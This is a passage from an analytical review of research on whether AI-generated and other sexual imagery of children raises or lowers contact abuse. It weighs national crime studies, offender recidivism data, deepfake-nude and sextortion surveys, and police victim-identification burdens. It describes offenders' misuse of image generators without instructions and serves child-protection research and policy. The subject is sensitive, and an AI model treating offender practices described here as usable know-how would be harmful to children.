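The estimates conflict slightly less than their opposite signs suggest. The Norwegian draft described its estimates for rape and all sex crime as statistically significant, but not its estimate for child abuse, and Nolte summarises the published Norwegian finding as no response. The German estimate is only just statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of about −1.16 to −0.02.

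Both estimates are implausibly large if taken literally. Good Authority calculated that a 50-point rise in internet use would account for about half of Norway's rapes and a third of its child sexual abuse. The German estimate is even harder to accept, because about 84% of households could get DSL by the later period, which at 0.59 per point implies about 50 fewer cases per 100,000 people, nearly five times the number police recorded. Nolte's method estimates an effect only for villages near the limit, so applying it to the whole country is not a fair test of the study, but an effect of that size is hard to believe even for those villages.

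The comparison behind it is also weak. In the child abuse sample, being outside the limit lowered DSL coverage by less than five percentage points. The corresponding gap in recorded abuse is about 0.28 cases per 10,000 people, or one extra case every 18 years in a village of 2,000. Nolte found no significant evidence that the two groups of villages were already diverging between 1996 and 1999. However, the estimated divergence was half the size of the later effect and in the same direction, and the margin of error was wide enough to include a divergence larger than the effect. Estimates from other specifications range from −0.23 to −1.04 per 100,000, and the effect for 2005 and 2006 alone was not significant.

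*Sex Crime, Murder, and Broadband Internet Expansion* (Nolte 2016), an earlier draft of the 2017 paper, reported that broadband in one municipality was associated with more rape and more child abuse in neighbouring ones. The 2017 version does not feature this result, but its method compares municipalities on the same exchange, which are generally close together. If broadband shifted some offending to neighbouring municipalities, the ones with DSL would look safer by comparison even if the total number of offences had not changed.

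Nolte suggests several reasons for the difference from Norway. The Norwegian study followed year-to-year changes soon after broadband arrived, while the German one compared periods nine years apart. Nolte's evidence also came only from small, relatively remote places, unlike Norway's. Pornographic videotapes may already have been so common in Germany that broadband did little to change access to adult pornography, which might explain why rape did not rise. Broadband may also have brought Germans more illegal imagery.

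That last suggestion is the closest these studies come to the substitution hypothesis. In two German states, more DSL was associated with more recorded cases of illegal pornography, clearly in 2007 and 2008, and in the state with detailed records, over 90% of these cases involved children. Places where such cases increased also tended to have less recorded child abuse, with roughly one fewer abuse case for every 20 additional pornography cases. But that link is statistically weak, and the number of recorded pornography cases depends on police work as well as use.

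Nolte also infers from a change in how often police solved cases that the abusers missing from the figures were mostly relatives and family acquaintances. This fits poorly with the outlet theory because, as Seto notes, men who abuse children in their own families are unlikely to be paedophilic. Either Nolte's inference is wrong or something other than sexual imagery of children lowered the figures.

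### Why crime figures since 2022 cannot settle the matter

All this research predates image generators, and its methods are hard to apply to them. Broadband arrived town by town, so researchers could compare towns that had it with towns that didn't yet. Ó Ciardha and colleagues date the wider misuse of image generation to the release of open diffusion models in 2021 and 2022, and those models became available almost everywhere at once. Without places that got the models late or kept them out, researchers are again limited to comparing one period with another.

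Japan shows how misleading it could be to blame image generators for a rise in sex offences just because the two coincided. *No. of serious sex offenses in Japan rises sharply in 2022*, from Japan Today, reports that recorded cases of forced intercourse reached their highest level since a 2017 law redefined the offence. Image generators took off that year, but recorded crime of all kinds also rose, for the first time in 20 years, and no synthetic CSAM had yet come to light.

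Recorded offences are also becoming a worse measure of contact offending. ECPAT Norway (2019), part of a network that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children, reported that Norwegian police attributed a rise in recorded rapes of under-14s to abuse committed over the internet. Figures that combine these cases with in-person assaults could rise while contact offences fall. Totals for all sex crime also include image offences. In Germany in 2009, distributing pornographic material made up 24% of recorded sex crime, so these totals can rise because police find more synthetic images.

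Delayed reporting is another obstacle. German police statistics count an offence in the year somebody reports it, and many victims of child abuse say nothing for years, so a child abused in 2024 may not appear in the figures until the 2030s. Any effect of synthetic imagery so far would also be small compared with these distortions, unless a large share of potential offenders were already using it.

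### What carries over to synthetic images

The national studies are evidence against the strongest version of the escalation hypothesis, that easy access to sexual images of children reliably causes a great deal more abuse. Denmark, Japan and the Czech Republic all tolerated private possession for years, and their recorded figures show no such increase. For the hypothesis to hold, changes in reporting would have had to hide a very large increase. A moderate increase or decrease could have escaped notice.

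These studies offer much less support for the claim that synthetic images would protect children. People in those countries went from almost no legal pornography to plenty. Anyone who can run an image generator today already has unlimited adult pornography, so the question is what more child imagery would add. The Czech study cites research suggesting that many abusers turn to a child as a substitute for someone else. If pornography did keep some of those men from offending, adult pornography could have done so, and legalising synthetic images of children would add no further protection.

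"Pornography and Sex Crimes in the Czech Republic" also proposes a more direct test. The country had just outlawed child pornography, and the paper suggests checking whether abuse rose or fell over the next five to ten years. Because adult pornography remained legal, the effects of this ban would be much more relevant to synthetic imagery than the events of 1989. The test would still concern photographs of real children, though, and rely on what victims told the police.

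## What studies of users and offenders show

Studies of individuals can show whether the people who use sexual images of children also abuse children, which national crime figures cannot. But the two most quoted results seem to contradict each other. In one American prison programme, 85% of men serving sentences for CSAM offences admitted that they had abused a child. When researchers followed CSAM offenders for about five years after their cases, official records showed a new contact offence by only 1.5%. Both figures may be right, because the 85% includes any past abuse the men admitted, while the 1.5% includes only new offences that the authorities detected after punishing them.

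Nearly all of this research concerns people who used images of real children. Anything it implies about wholly synthetic images is an inference.

### How many had already abused a child

Estimates of how many offenders had already committed a contact offence run from 1% to 85% across four studies. *Contact sexual offending by men with online sexual offenses* (Seto, Hanson and Babchishin, 2011) combined earlier studies of men who had committed sexual offences online. *The consumption of Internet child pornography and violent and sex offending* (Endrass, Urbaniok and colleagues, 2009) studied 231 Swiss men whom police had traced as customers of a commercial website. *Federal Sentencing of Child Pornography* (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2021) covers 1,340 people whom federal courts sentenced in fiscal year 2019 for possessing, receiving or distributing CSAM, but not for producing it. *The 'Butner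 Study' Redux* (Bourke and Hernandez, 2009) studied 155 men in a treatment programme at a federal prison in Butner, North Carolina.

| Source | People | What counts as a past contact offence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endrass and colleagues | 231 Swiss website customers | A conviction for child sexual abuse | 1% |
| Seto, Hanson and Babchishin | 4,464 online offenders in 21 samples | An offence in official records | 12% |
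| U.S. Sentencing Commission | 1,340 federal offenders | An offence against a minor, including allegations and attempts | 29% |
| Seto, Hanson and Babchishin | 523 online offenders in 6 studies | The man's own admission | 55% |
| Bourke and Hernandez | 155 men in prison treatment | The man's own admission by the end of treatment | 85% |

Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers counted. Official records miss unreported abuse, so the share of men found to have committed abuse is higher when researchers count allegations, and higher still when they ask the men themselves.

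The rest comes from which men they studied. The Swiss men had paid by credit card, and 45% held jobs that required a university-level qualification. In an early Canadian sample that Endrass and colleagues describe, 24% had a conviction for a contact offence against a minor. How police find a man also matters. *A meta-analysis of recidivism rates* (Baskurt, Babchishin and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which men whose CSAM came to light during another investigation posed a higher risk than men whom undercover officers caught.

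The Butner figure is the most disputed. At sentencing, 40 of the 155 men were known to have committed contact offences, against 75 victims. By the end of treatment, 131 men had admitted such offences, against 1,777 victims. At least 91 of the 115 men with no known contact offence had therefore disclosed one. The number of victims reported per man varied widely, with an average of 13.6 and a standard deviation of 30.

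Critics suspect that the programme encouraged men to confess to crimes they had not committed. It strongly emphasised full disclosure, and about half the men took polygraph tests, which many scientists consider unreliable. Nobody could check the confessions, because the men listed their victims without identifying details. Bourke and Hernandez reply that sex offenders more often hide crimes than invent them, that these men had fixed sentences and could not win early release by confessing, and that the polygraphs showed no sign of over-reporting. These replies are reasonable, and it's hard to believe that most of the 91 men made up their accounts.

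The sample is a bigger problem. Every man had volunteered for treatment, and the study left out 46 of the 201 eligible men because they had spent less than six months in the programme. Bourke and Hernandez acknowledge that volunteers might be the worst offenders or the least bad. They are less careful when they write that fewer than 2% of the men who arrived with no known contact offence proved to be "just pictures" cases. That figure counts only the two men who denied any contact offence and passed a polygraph, but 15 of the 24 who denied one never took the test.

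The study is good evidence that a clean record doesn't rule out that a CSAM offender has abused a child. It can't be used to estimate what share of all CSAM users have abused a child.

### What the American 43.9% figure counts

The U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the sentencing guidelines for federal courts, found that 48.0% of the 1,340 offenders it studied had engaged in "aggravating conduct". Among those sentenced for possession, the least serious of the three offences, the share was 43.9%. This category is much broader than child abuse. It includes non-contact offences, such as soliciting a minor or sending a minor pornography, and earlier convictions for possessing or distributing CSAM. The Commission also counted conduct that never led to a conviction, and attempts in which the supposed child was an undercover police officer.

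Of the 1,340 offenders, 29.3% had a contact offence against a minor in their files. Courts had convicted 11.1% of such an offence, and the files of 15.5% contained an admission or allegation of one. Some offenders fell into more than one of these groups.

The overall share was lower in fiscal year 2010, at 35.1%, or 581 of 1,654 offenders. Of those 581, 61 qualified only because the U.S. Sentencing Commission included allegations, according to a Commission presentation. The share could have risen to 48.0% by 2019 without CSAM users becoming more dangerous. Baskurt and colleagues suggest that police, who have more cases than they can investigate, may put higher-risk suspects first. If prosecutors took fewer cases against men with no other known offences, the percentage would rise.

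The Commission collected these figures to help judges distinguish between offenders, and they suit that purpose, but they cannot show that imagery causes abuse. The Commission recorded whether the conduct came before or alongside the offence that brought the person to court, which does not show whether it came before he first used CSAM. It also had no comparison group of similar men who had never used the material.

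Where researchers do know something about the order of events, the abuse often came before the images. The vast majority of men in the Butner programme said they had abused a child before they looked for CSAM online. Bourke and Hernandez believe that the material harms the people who use it, but they called it presumptuous to conclude that the internet causes contact offending. Their findings don't support the substitution hypothesis either, because they don't report whether the men abused fewer children once they had images.

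A shared cause could also explain why the two kinds of offending go together. According to *Internet Facilitated Sexual Offending*, from the US Justice Department's SMART Office, CSAM use is so closely related to paedophilia that the American Psychiatric Association's manual treats it as relevant to the diagnosis. A man with paedophilia may seek out both images and children without either leading to the other.

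The U.S. Sentencing Commission reviewed the research on causation for its 2012 report to Congress. It found that most studies suggested viewing CSAM did not by itself cause people to commit other sex offences if they had no other risk factors, chiefly antisocial traits and deviant sexual beliefs. It also found that viewing did not make offences against children less likely, which is evidence against the substitution argument. Offenders who said they used CSAM to prevent worse behaviour were less likely than others to take responsibility for their actions.

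### How many offend again

Follow-up studies at least establish the order of events, because researchers start with people whom police have caught with CSAM and count their later offences. Seto, Hanson and Babchishin combined nine such studies, covering 2,630 men. Over follow-up periods of 18 months to six years, 4.6% committed a new sexual offence of some kind. The studies broke down offences by type for only 1,247 men, of whom 25 (2.0%) committed a contact offence and 43 (3.4%) a new CSAM offence.

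Endrass and colleagues followed 231 Swiss men for six years in the study that Moen and Sterri cited in defence of computer-generated images. None of the men was convicted of a new contact offence. When the researchers also counted charges and open investigations, they found nine men with new pornography cases and two suspected of abusing a child, one of whom already had a conviction for a contact offence.

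The data on these 231 men can't support the firm conclusion Moen and Sterri drew from them, that possession alone does not predict contact offending by men with no earlier contact offence. With only two cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3%. The study also had no comparison group of similar men who had not bought the material, so it could not show whether two cases was more or fewer than expected.

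Baskurt and colleagues provide the estimate that covers the most people, with 25,978 across 30 samples. Official records showed that 5.9% committed a new sexual offence over an average of 4.7 years. The rate was 1.5% for contact offences and 4.1% for CSAM offences. Among people whose known sexual offences all involved images, 0.6% went on to commit a contact offence, compared with 8.8% of those who already had a contact offence on record.

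That gap is probably the most useful finding in this literature for police and probation officers, who have to decide whom to watch. Public Safety Canada's *Internet Sexual Offenders*, a summary of the 2011 meta-analysis, had already suggested that intensive services for the many very low-risk offenders might not be the best use of limited resources.

The 1.5% estimate may be a little low. It comes from a fixed-effect model, which assumes the same underlying rate in every study, but the rates differed far more than chance would explain. A random-effects model, which allows the true rate to vary between studies, gives 2.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1% to 3.7%. Baskurt and colleagues caution that such models may be unreliable with fewer than 30 studies. They also say that contact reoffending has risen since the 2011 meta-analysis, but this depends on their recalculating the earlier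 rate as 0.7%. Seto, Hanson and Babchishin published a rate of 2.0%, which would mean that contact reoffending has fallen.

### What low reoffending rates can and cannot rule out

Baskurt and colleagues conclude that their results do not support the "gateway" hypothesis that committing lesser offences makes a person more likely to commit serious ones. Their results are strong evidence against the claim that most people caught with CSAM will soon abuse a child, but much weaker evidence on whether the images themselves raise or lower risk.

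One reason is that the studies follow people after the authorities have intervened. Of 1,093 American offenders who left prison or started probation in 2015, police arrested 14 (1.3%) for a contact offence within three years, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission. But nearly all had been to prison, and the typical term of supervised release was ten years, so most were under supervision throughout. Many may also have stopped using CSAM or used less of it, so their low arrest rate is weak evidence of how often people who use it regularly commit contact offences.

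The image-only group, with its 0.6% rate, also leaves out some of the people who matter most, men whose use of images had already led them to abuse a child by the time of their arrest. If police discover both crimes at once, researchers class the man as a mixed offender. Studies could correct for this by recording which kind of offence came first, but Baskurt and colleagues found only one sample that did.

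Official records also miss much reoffending. In the four samples that asked people directly, 38.3% admitted a new CSAM offence, about nine times the official rate. These samples were small and their results ranged from 10% to 86%, so the average is unreliable. The highest figure comes from a Berlin treatment programme for men attracted to children, where 42 of 49 participants admitted using CSAM again within a year, though police had arrested none of them.

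New contact offences may be less hidden, because a child or another witness can report them. But only two of the self-report studies covered them, and one had six participants. In the other, 3.8% of participants reported a new contact offence within about two and a half years. Baskurt and colleagues describe this as similar to the official rate, although it is more than twice as high and covers a period about half as long. Nearly a third of the 132 men in that study had a history of contact offences, which probably explains much of the difference.

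### Whether pornography adds to other risks

The research so far starts with people who used images, but *Pornography use and sexual aggression* (Kingston, Fedoroff and colleagues, 2008) studied 341 men who had sexually abused children. The researchers asked the men about their pornography use and checked for new offences up to 15 years after release. Frequent use predicted reoffending mainly among men whose other characteristics already put them at higher risk. But at every level of risk, men who had viewed deviant pornography were more likely to reoffend than men who had not.

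This is better evidence for escalation than the overlap between past offences, because the men had used the pornography before they reoffended and the comparison took account of their other risks. It does not show that the pornography caused the reoffending, because men who seek out deviant pornography may already have stronger deviant interests, which standard risk scores may not fully measure. "Deviant" also covered violent pornography, so the finding is not specific to images of children. As Endrass and colleagues point out, a study of contact offenders cannot show how pornography affects people who have never committed a contact offence.

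Studies of pornography in general have found a similar pattern. *Predicting sexual aggression* (2007) found that heavy use improved the prediction of sexual aggression even after accounting for other risk factors, but only among men whose other characteristics already put them at higher risk. Kingston, Malamuth and colleagues (2009) reviewed experiments and surveys in criminal and non-criminal populations and concluded that pornography can be a risk factor mainly for men who use it often and score high on other risk factors.

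This fits Seto's Motivation-Facilitation Model, which predicts the largest effect among people already at high risk. If synthetic CSAM works the same way, studies of image-only offenders would be unlikely to detect the harm, because they include few high-risk men.

### People the police have not caught

Police catch very few of the people who use CSAM. *Child Sexual Abuse Material Users on the Darknet* (2025), a psychiatric study, cites an estimate that around 4% of adult men occasionally use the material for sexual purposes. In the United States, which has roughly 130 million adult men, that rate would mean about five million users. The Sentencing Commission's data for a whole year cover 1,340 offenders. State courts sentence many more, and the 4% is a rough estimate, but convicted offenders are plainly a small and unusual part of all users.

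Insoll and colleagues (2022) anonymously surveyed people who were searching for CSAM. According to Ó Ciardha and colleagues, respondents who used CSAM more often, or who viewed more extreme material, were more likely to have sought direct contact with children, particularly online. A substantial share feared that using CSAM would cause their sexual behaviour to escalate.

The survey reached people who don't appear in court records and who had little reason to fear punishment for answering honestly. But respondents chose whether to take part. People worried about their behaviour may have been more willing to respond, which would exaggerate both the fear and the contact-seeking. The survey also would have missed anyone who had stopped searching for CSAM because they had lost interest or found something else that satisfied them.

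The association also has more than one possible explanation. Heavy use might lead people to approach children, or a strong sexual interest in children might lead to both the heavy use and the approaches. Seeking contact with children online is dangerous, but it does not always end in an in-person offence, so the survey does not measure contact offending directly.

Riegel's online survey, summarised by Endrass and colleagues, had much more reassuring results. It questioned men who described themselves as sexually attracted to boys, and 84.5% said that CSAM rarely or never increased their desire for sexual acts with minors. These men had an interest in giving that answer. Even if they were all honest, up to 15.5% did not give it, and a minority of that size could account for a serious increase in abuse.

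The two surveys mainly show how much the results depend on who answers. Reconciling them would be easier if researchers could identify in advance which users are likely to move on to contact offences, but psychological measures do this only imperfectly. *Developmental and Psychological Profiles, Risk Assessment, and Recidivism*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a study of 190 men who were attracted to children and whose offences, if any, were unknown to the authorities. Preoccupation with sex was among the traits most consistently related to using CSAM, both with and without contact offending. In related research, no single changeable trait cleanly separated men who had only used images from men who had abused a child.

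### Dolls and fictional material

Child-like sex dolls and fictional sexual material are more like wholly synthetic images than photographs of abuse are, since neither needs to depict a real child. Craig Harper, Rebecca Lievesley and colleagues have surveyed people attracted to children about both. Doll owners were less preoccupied with sex than non-owners and reported less arousal to hypothetical scenarios of abuse. But they were more likely to treat other people as sexual objects, and they expected more enjoyment from a sexual encounter with a child.

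The lower preoccupation fits the outlet theory, while the greater expected enjoyment fits the view that the doll reinforces the fantasy. But a single survey cannot show that the dolls caused either difference, because people who buy a doll may already differ from people who don't. Perhaps they find it easier to separate fantasy from real children, or their fantasies are stronger. The same problem affects any survey that compares people who use drawings or stories with people who don't.

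None of these measures tracks actual offending, either. A man can become less preoccupied with sex without becoming less likely to abuse a child when he has the chance. Doll studies are also a limited guide to the effects of image generators, because a doll stays the same while a generator can keep producing new images. If tolerance and the search for novelty drive escalation, a study of dolls could miss the effect entirely.

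### What researchers know about AI-generated material

There is very little direct evidence. Wolbers, Cubitt and Cahill (2025) reviewed research on the subject for the Australian Institute of Criminology in *Artificial intelligence and child sexual abuse*. Among 985 records dated between January 2010 and March 2024, they found 33 studies that met their criteria. All 33 were about using AI to detect or investigate abuse, and none examined how offenders use AI.

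The review may have missed some relevant work. Wolbers and colleagues considered only research in English and screened only the first several hundred results from databases that returned a great many. Their search terms included "generative artificial intelligence" but not "deepfake", "virtual" or "computer-generated". They also excluded papers without original data, which would rule out theoretical arguments about harm or substitution. But the gap probably exists mainly because, as they explain, reports of offenders using AI had begun to emerge only the year before the search ended. In 2025, Ó Ciardha and colleagues still described research on AI-generated CSAM as emerging, and they drew mostly on studies of other material when they discussed its effect on users.

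Researchers have a record of what some users say to each other. Davy (2024), in *AI-produced child sexual abuse material*, searched a collection of dark web forums for posts from 2023 that mentioned AI. The search returned 19,951 results, nearly half of them hyperlinks, and the team analysed only a sample.

Forum members praised the people who made the images as "artists" and encouraged each other to learn how to make them. Few seemed to have any technical background. Some had started with milder images and moved on to more severe ones, which Davy suggests may reflect desensitisation. Members who wanted to improve their skills asked others to send them CSAM to practise with.

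That last finding counts against the substitution hypothesis, at least for these users, because wanting to make synthetic images gave them a reason to ask for more photographs of abuse. The finding on severity is weaker evidence for escalation. Davy doesn't report how many members moved to more extreme images, and some may have done so because they had become more skilled or the software had improved.

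The forum posts provide even less evidence about contact offending, which the analysis did not measure. They do not show whether members were already abusing children, whether any started or stopped after they began to use AI, or how joining such a forum affects a person's risk. The U.S. Sentencing Commission reviewed the research on online CSAM communities in 2012 and found no clear answer on whether greater involvement was associated with more offending of other kinds.

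Much of the material that the forum members wanted also depicted real children, particularly child actors and young sports stars. A person who used only wholly synthetic images on his own computer might never visit a forum. If such images keep some people away from photographs and from children, those people would be the least likely to appear in Davy's sample.

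## Harms that do not depend on what the viewer does next

Synthetic CSAM would still do harm even if the substitution hypothesis were true and everyone who used it became less likely to abuse a child. A girl whose classmates share a fake nude of her suffers whatever they do afterwards. Police who search for a child who does not exist also have less time to help real children.

People who defend substitution have wholly synthetic images in mind, so it matters which of these harms those images also cause. Most of the well-documented harms occur only when an image depicts a real child.

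| Harm | Manipulated image of a real child | Wholly synthetic image | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress and exposure of the child shown | Yes | No | Good that it happens, rough on how often |
| Sexual extortion | Yes | No | Good that it happens, unclear how much AI adds |
| Abuse by other children | Yes | No | Good |
| Grooming with explicit pictures | Yes | Yes | Reports of cases only |
| Training on photographs of abuse | Often | Sometimes | Good that it happens, little on how it affects survivors |
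| Lost police time and missed victims | Yes | Yes | Plausible but unmeasured |
| False claims that real recordings are fake | Yes | Yes | Some cases, no count |

### Children in the pictures

Offenders make new images of people whose abuse ended years ago. The IWF describes a woman it calls Olivia, who was abused between the ages of three and eight by someone she trusted. She is now in her twenties, and offenders have trained models on the pictures of her abuse and given those models away. Another offender shared links to models of 128 victims. Hash matching can block a photograph that a hotline has already seen, but a newly generated picture has a new hash, so hotlines have to find it and get it removed separately.

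The best evidence of how circulating images affect survivors predates image generators. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, cited by the IWF, nearly 70% of survivors constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen the images, and 30% said someone already had recognised them. A generated likeness can plausibly cause the same fear. It is unknown how much such a likeness adds to the harm for someone whose photographs already circulate, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether victims of AI-made images suffer a distinct kind of trauma. One survivor has pointed out that altered versions of old photographs might give the false impression that the abuse had not hurt her, a harm that copying the originals could not cause.

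For children with no history of abuse, the evidence comes mostly from surveys. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), by the American child-protection non-profit Thorn, reports that 1 in 17 teenagers (6%) has been the victim of a deepfake nude, a realistic fake nude of a real person. That is about 45 of the 724 teenagers in a survey from late 2024. The survey asked whether, to the best of their knowledge, anyone had ever used technology to create such an image of them, so the figure leaves out victims who never found out and may include crude, unconvincing edits. The rate was highest, at 10%, among boys aged 13 and 14, but the survey included only 146 of them.

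A year later, Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) reported that 4% of teenagers were victims. With samples of this size, the two-point drop could easily be chance, so the two surveys don't establish that the problem is shrinking. Even at the lower rate, a school with 1,000 teenagers would have about 40 victims. The IWF cites a study by UNICEF, ECPAT and Interpol in 11 countries, in which at least 1.2 million children (presumably scaled up from a survey) said someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes within the past year. In some of those countries, this was 1 child in 25.

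In Britain, under-18s can use a confidential service called Report Remove to ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. Children sent it 420 reports of faked imagery in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in the whole of 2025, which means the monthly rate more than doubled, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026). The count includes any report in which the child believes at least one image is fake, whether it was made with AI or ordinary editing software, and whether or not it is illegal.

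Analysts confirmed illegal imagery in 268 of these reports in the first half of 2026 and 221 in 2025. They judged only whether the imagery was illegal and took the child's word that some of it was fake. One report can contain both genuine and faked pictures, so the illegal picture may sometimes be the genuine one.

Some of the increase may also come from greater use of the service. Children could not mark an image as fake before 2025, and total reports rose by 66% that year to 1,894, according to the IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’* (2026). The 397 reports of fakes were 21% of that total. A comparable percentage for 2026 would show whether fakes are becoming more common or more children are asking for help.

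Surveys and hotline counts differ on who the victims are. In Thorn's newer survey, 5% of teenage boys and 2% of girls reported a deepfake nude of themselves. Yet girls appeared in 97% of the illegal AI images for which the IWF recorded the child's sex in 2025. The difference may arise because the IWF finds images that people post for sexual use, while a survey also picks up pictures that a bully sends to a few friends or an extortionist keeps as a threat. According to the IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*, 95% of extortion reports to Report Remove involve boys, so extortion could account for many of the boys in the survey.

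Wholly synthetic images avoid these harms because nobody can recognise the child in them. They may still involve real victims, because the model may have been trained on photographs of abuse. Some survivors object strongly to photographs of their abuse helping to produce new sexual images, even if none of those images looks like them. That objection would not apply to a model whose developer had removed all such photographs from the training data.

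### Extortion

In sexual extortion, someone threatens to share a sexual image of a person unless they pay, send more images or do something else. The offender used to need a real image, which he had to trick or pressure the child into sending. A convincing fake removes that step, so he can threaten any child whose photograph he can find.

Estimates of how often offenders use fabricated images in sexual extortion vary widely. Wolbers, Cubitt and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents*, surveyed 1,953 people aged 16 to 18. Of the 11.3% who had experienced sexual extortion, about two in five said the offender had used digitally manipulated material. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite an American analysis of financial extortion reports to NCMEC, in which 11% of those with identifiable tactics involved fabricated sexual images.

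The two numbers measure different things. The Australian survey covered victims' lifetime experiences, included every kind of demand and counted any digital manipulation. The American analysis covered only reported demands for money and depended on what each report mentioned. Both suggest that fabricated images are an established part of extortion, but neither separates out images made with generative AI.

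Most victims of sexual extortion have never met the offender in person. *Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents*, a summary from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reports that this was true of 64.6% of victims in the Australian survey, including 74.4% of boys and 58.8% of girls. Similarly, Thorn (2025) found in an American survey that one in three victims knew the offender offline. These figures cover all victims of extortion, so the pattern may differ where the image was fake.

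Offenders' demands also bear on the substitution argument. Offenders demanded money from 79.3% of the Australian boys, and demanded further intimate material from 59.5% of the girls and 18.3% of the boys. When an offender uses a fake picture to make a girl send a real one, the synthetic image leads to a new photograph of a real child instead of replacing one.

The evidence is less clear on whether AI has increased total extortion. In Thorn's annual surveys, the share of American minors who reported it fell from 6% in 2023 to 4% in 2025, although the wording of the question changed slightly. British extortion reports reached a record in 2026, but their number depends on how many children know about the reporting service and choose to use it.

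Survey design can also affect the estimates. The 2024 survey behind the 1-in-17 figure found that 20% of teenagers had experienced extortion, while the 2025 survey found 6%. Thorn suggests that the respondents' ages and the order of the questions may explain part of the difference. If the 2024 survey overstated extortion, it might have overstated deepfake victimisation too.

There is much less doubt about how badly extortion can hurt a child. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *New research examines the impacts of sexual extortion on children under 18* describes a review that found psychological harm, financial loss and further victimisation, including stalking and physical assault. Ó Ciardha and colleagues add that a number of cases have been linked to self-harm and suicide. This research covers extortion in general. A fake image could be less frightening because the child knows it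 is false, but the threat depends on what other people will believe. Teenagers told Internet Matters, an online safety organisation, that they considered abuse with nude deepfakes worse than abuse with real images, partly because the victim may not know that the picture exists or who made it.

Offenders may also show children explicit pictures to make sexual contact seem normal, and wholly synthetic pictures would serve this purpose too. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite reports of such grooming but do not estimate how common it is or address whether offenders would have used other pictures instead.

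### Abuse by other children

Many of the people who make sexual images of children are children themselves. In one Spanish case the IWF describes, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims, and 11 boys had helped to make or share the pictures. In 2024, a wave of deepfake abuse in South Korea reached more than 200 schools, universities and military units, and teenagers made up over 80% of those arrested.

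In a Thorn survey, 2% of American teenagers said they had made a deepfake nude of somebody else. In a British survey that the IWF cites, 12% of those aged 13 to 17 said they had seen people their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others. The second figure may be higher because many pupils can see what one classmate makes, and because people tend not to admit making such images, even in an anonymous survey.

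The substitution argument hardly applies to these cases. It concerns people, usually adults, who have a sexual interest in children and might otherwise abuse a child or look for photographs of abuse. A 15-year-old attracted to a classmate of the same age is not in that group, and there is usually no contact offence for the picture to prevent. Ó Ciardha and colleagues list arousal, curiosity, peer pressure, revenge and bullying as motives. For revenge or bullying, a picture of a child who does not exist would be useless, because the aim is for other people to recognise the victim.

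A girl shown in a fake nude has not agreed to it and may not even know about it, and the picture could spread. This is true even if the boy who made it would otherwise have pressured her to send a real one. That may sometimes be the case, and sparing her the pressure would count for something. Moen's case for computer-generated images does not apply here, since it assumes that the child is invented.

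Teenage offenders also complicate enforcement. YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026), a commentary from a British youth justice centre, notes that children may use these apps without understanding that the apps or the images are illegal. It says diversion, a response outside the criminal courts, is likely to be appropriate, and warns that an extortionist may have coerced a young suspect. Many cases never reach the police. Of about 45 teenage victims in Thorn's 2024 survey, 48% told a parent or another trusted relative, 34% reported the culprit to their school and 30% went to the police.

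### Telling real victims from invented ones

When police find an unfamiliar abuse image, they need to know whether it shows a child they could rescue. No test can reliably determine this, so they depend on clues such as the file's source and whether anyone recognises the child. Visual mistakes in synthetic images are now of little use because, by 2026, IWF analysts had largely stopped finding them, apart from slight blurring and some distorted background figures in complicated videos.

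Technology companies could report whether a file is AI-generated, but they do so inconsistently. According to Ó Ciardha and colleagues, some label a file as AI-generated only when they are confident or when their own service produced it, and others don't label files at all. One understandable reason is the fear of mislabelling a real photograph of a child in immediate danger.

Overlooking a real victim is usually far worse than wasting time on a fake, so it makes sense for police to treat doubtful images as real. If missing a real child is 100 times as bad as one wasted search, police should investigate any image with more than about a 1% chance of being real. A convincing synthetic image will nearly always pass that threshold, so police will spend about as much time on it as on a photograph, at least until they find out it is synthetic.

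Offenders may also exploit the confusion. The IWF has seen some discuss using AI to disguise the people and places in real recordings of abuse. An investigator might correctly detect that AI altered such a file but wrongly conclude that no child needs help.

Both the IWF and Ó Ciardha and colleagues write that this sorting delays help for children in danger. The reasoning is sound, but neither supports it with a number of hours, a backlog or a count of delayed rescues. Both rely on other reports that raise the same concern. The nearest thing to a measurement is a survey in which 56% of law enforcement professionals had encountered "nudify" tools used on minors. That figure suggests such cases are common but doesn't show how long they take, and the cases involve children whom somebody can usually identify.

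The volumes don't yet suggest that synthetic images are overwhelming anyone. They made up about 1% of the images the IWF acted on in 2025, and the largest known influx of useless AI-linked reports came from Amazon's scans of its training data, not from synthetic images. Still, 1% probably understates the work involved. Police can match a copy of a known photograph to its fingerprint and don't need to look for the victim again, but a newly generated image has no known fingerprint to match. Analysts also record some synthetic images as photographs. A useful study would ask victim identification units how many hours, and what share of their total time, they spend on images that turn out to be synthetic.

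Part of the burden comes from enforcing the ban. According to the IWF, Europol coordinated an operation across 19 countries in February 2025 against a group that distributed fully AI-generated CSAM, and the operation identified 273 suspects and led to 25 arrests. If wholly synthetic images were legal, police could drop cases like this unless they suspected other crimes. They would still have to work out which images were synthetic, and that job could grow as more of them circulated.

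The same uncertainty helps defendants who claim that a genuine recording is AI-made, and the claim becomes more believable as the public learns what AI can do. Researchers call this advantage the "liar's dividend". The IWF says such arguments are limited at present, but it gives no count of how often defendants make them or succeed with them.

How much a defendant gains by claiming that an image or recording is fake depends on the charge and the country. In Britain, a realistic fake is as illegal as a photograph, so the claim offers little protection against a possession charge. But if a recording is evidence that the defendant abused a child, its authenticity could decide the case in any country. YJLC expects such disputes to become more common and advises lawyers to consult experts early. Wholly synthetic images contribute to this harm even if nobody uses one to deceive a court, because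 their existence makes the claim believable.

### Whether synthetic images replace photographs of abuse

Synthetic images could also reduce abuse by driving photographs of real abuse out of the market. The US Supreme Court suggested in 2002 that virtual images would do this if they were indistinguishable from the real ones.

Synthetic images would replace photographs only if the people who want photographs found the synthetic ones just as convincing, cheaper or easier to get, less risky, and acceptable as a replacement.

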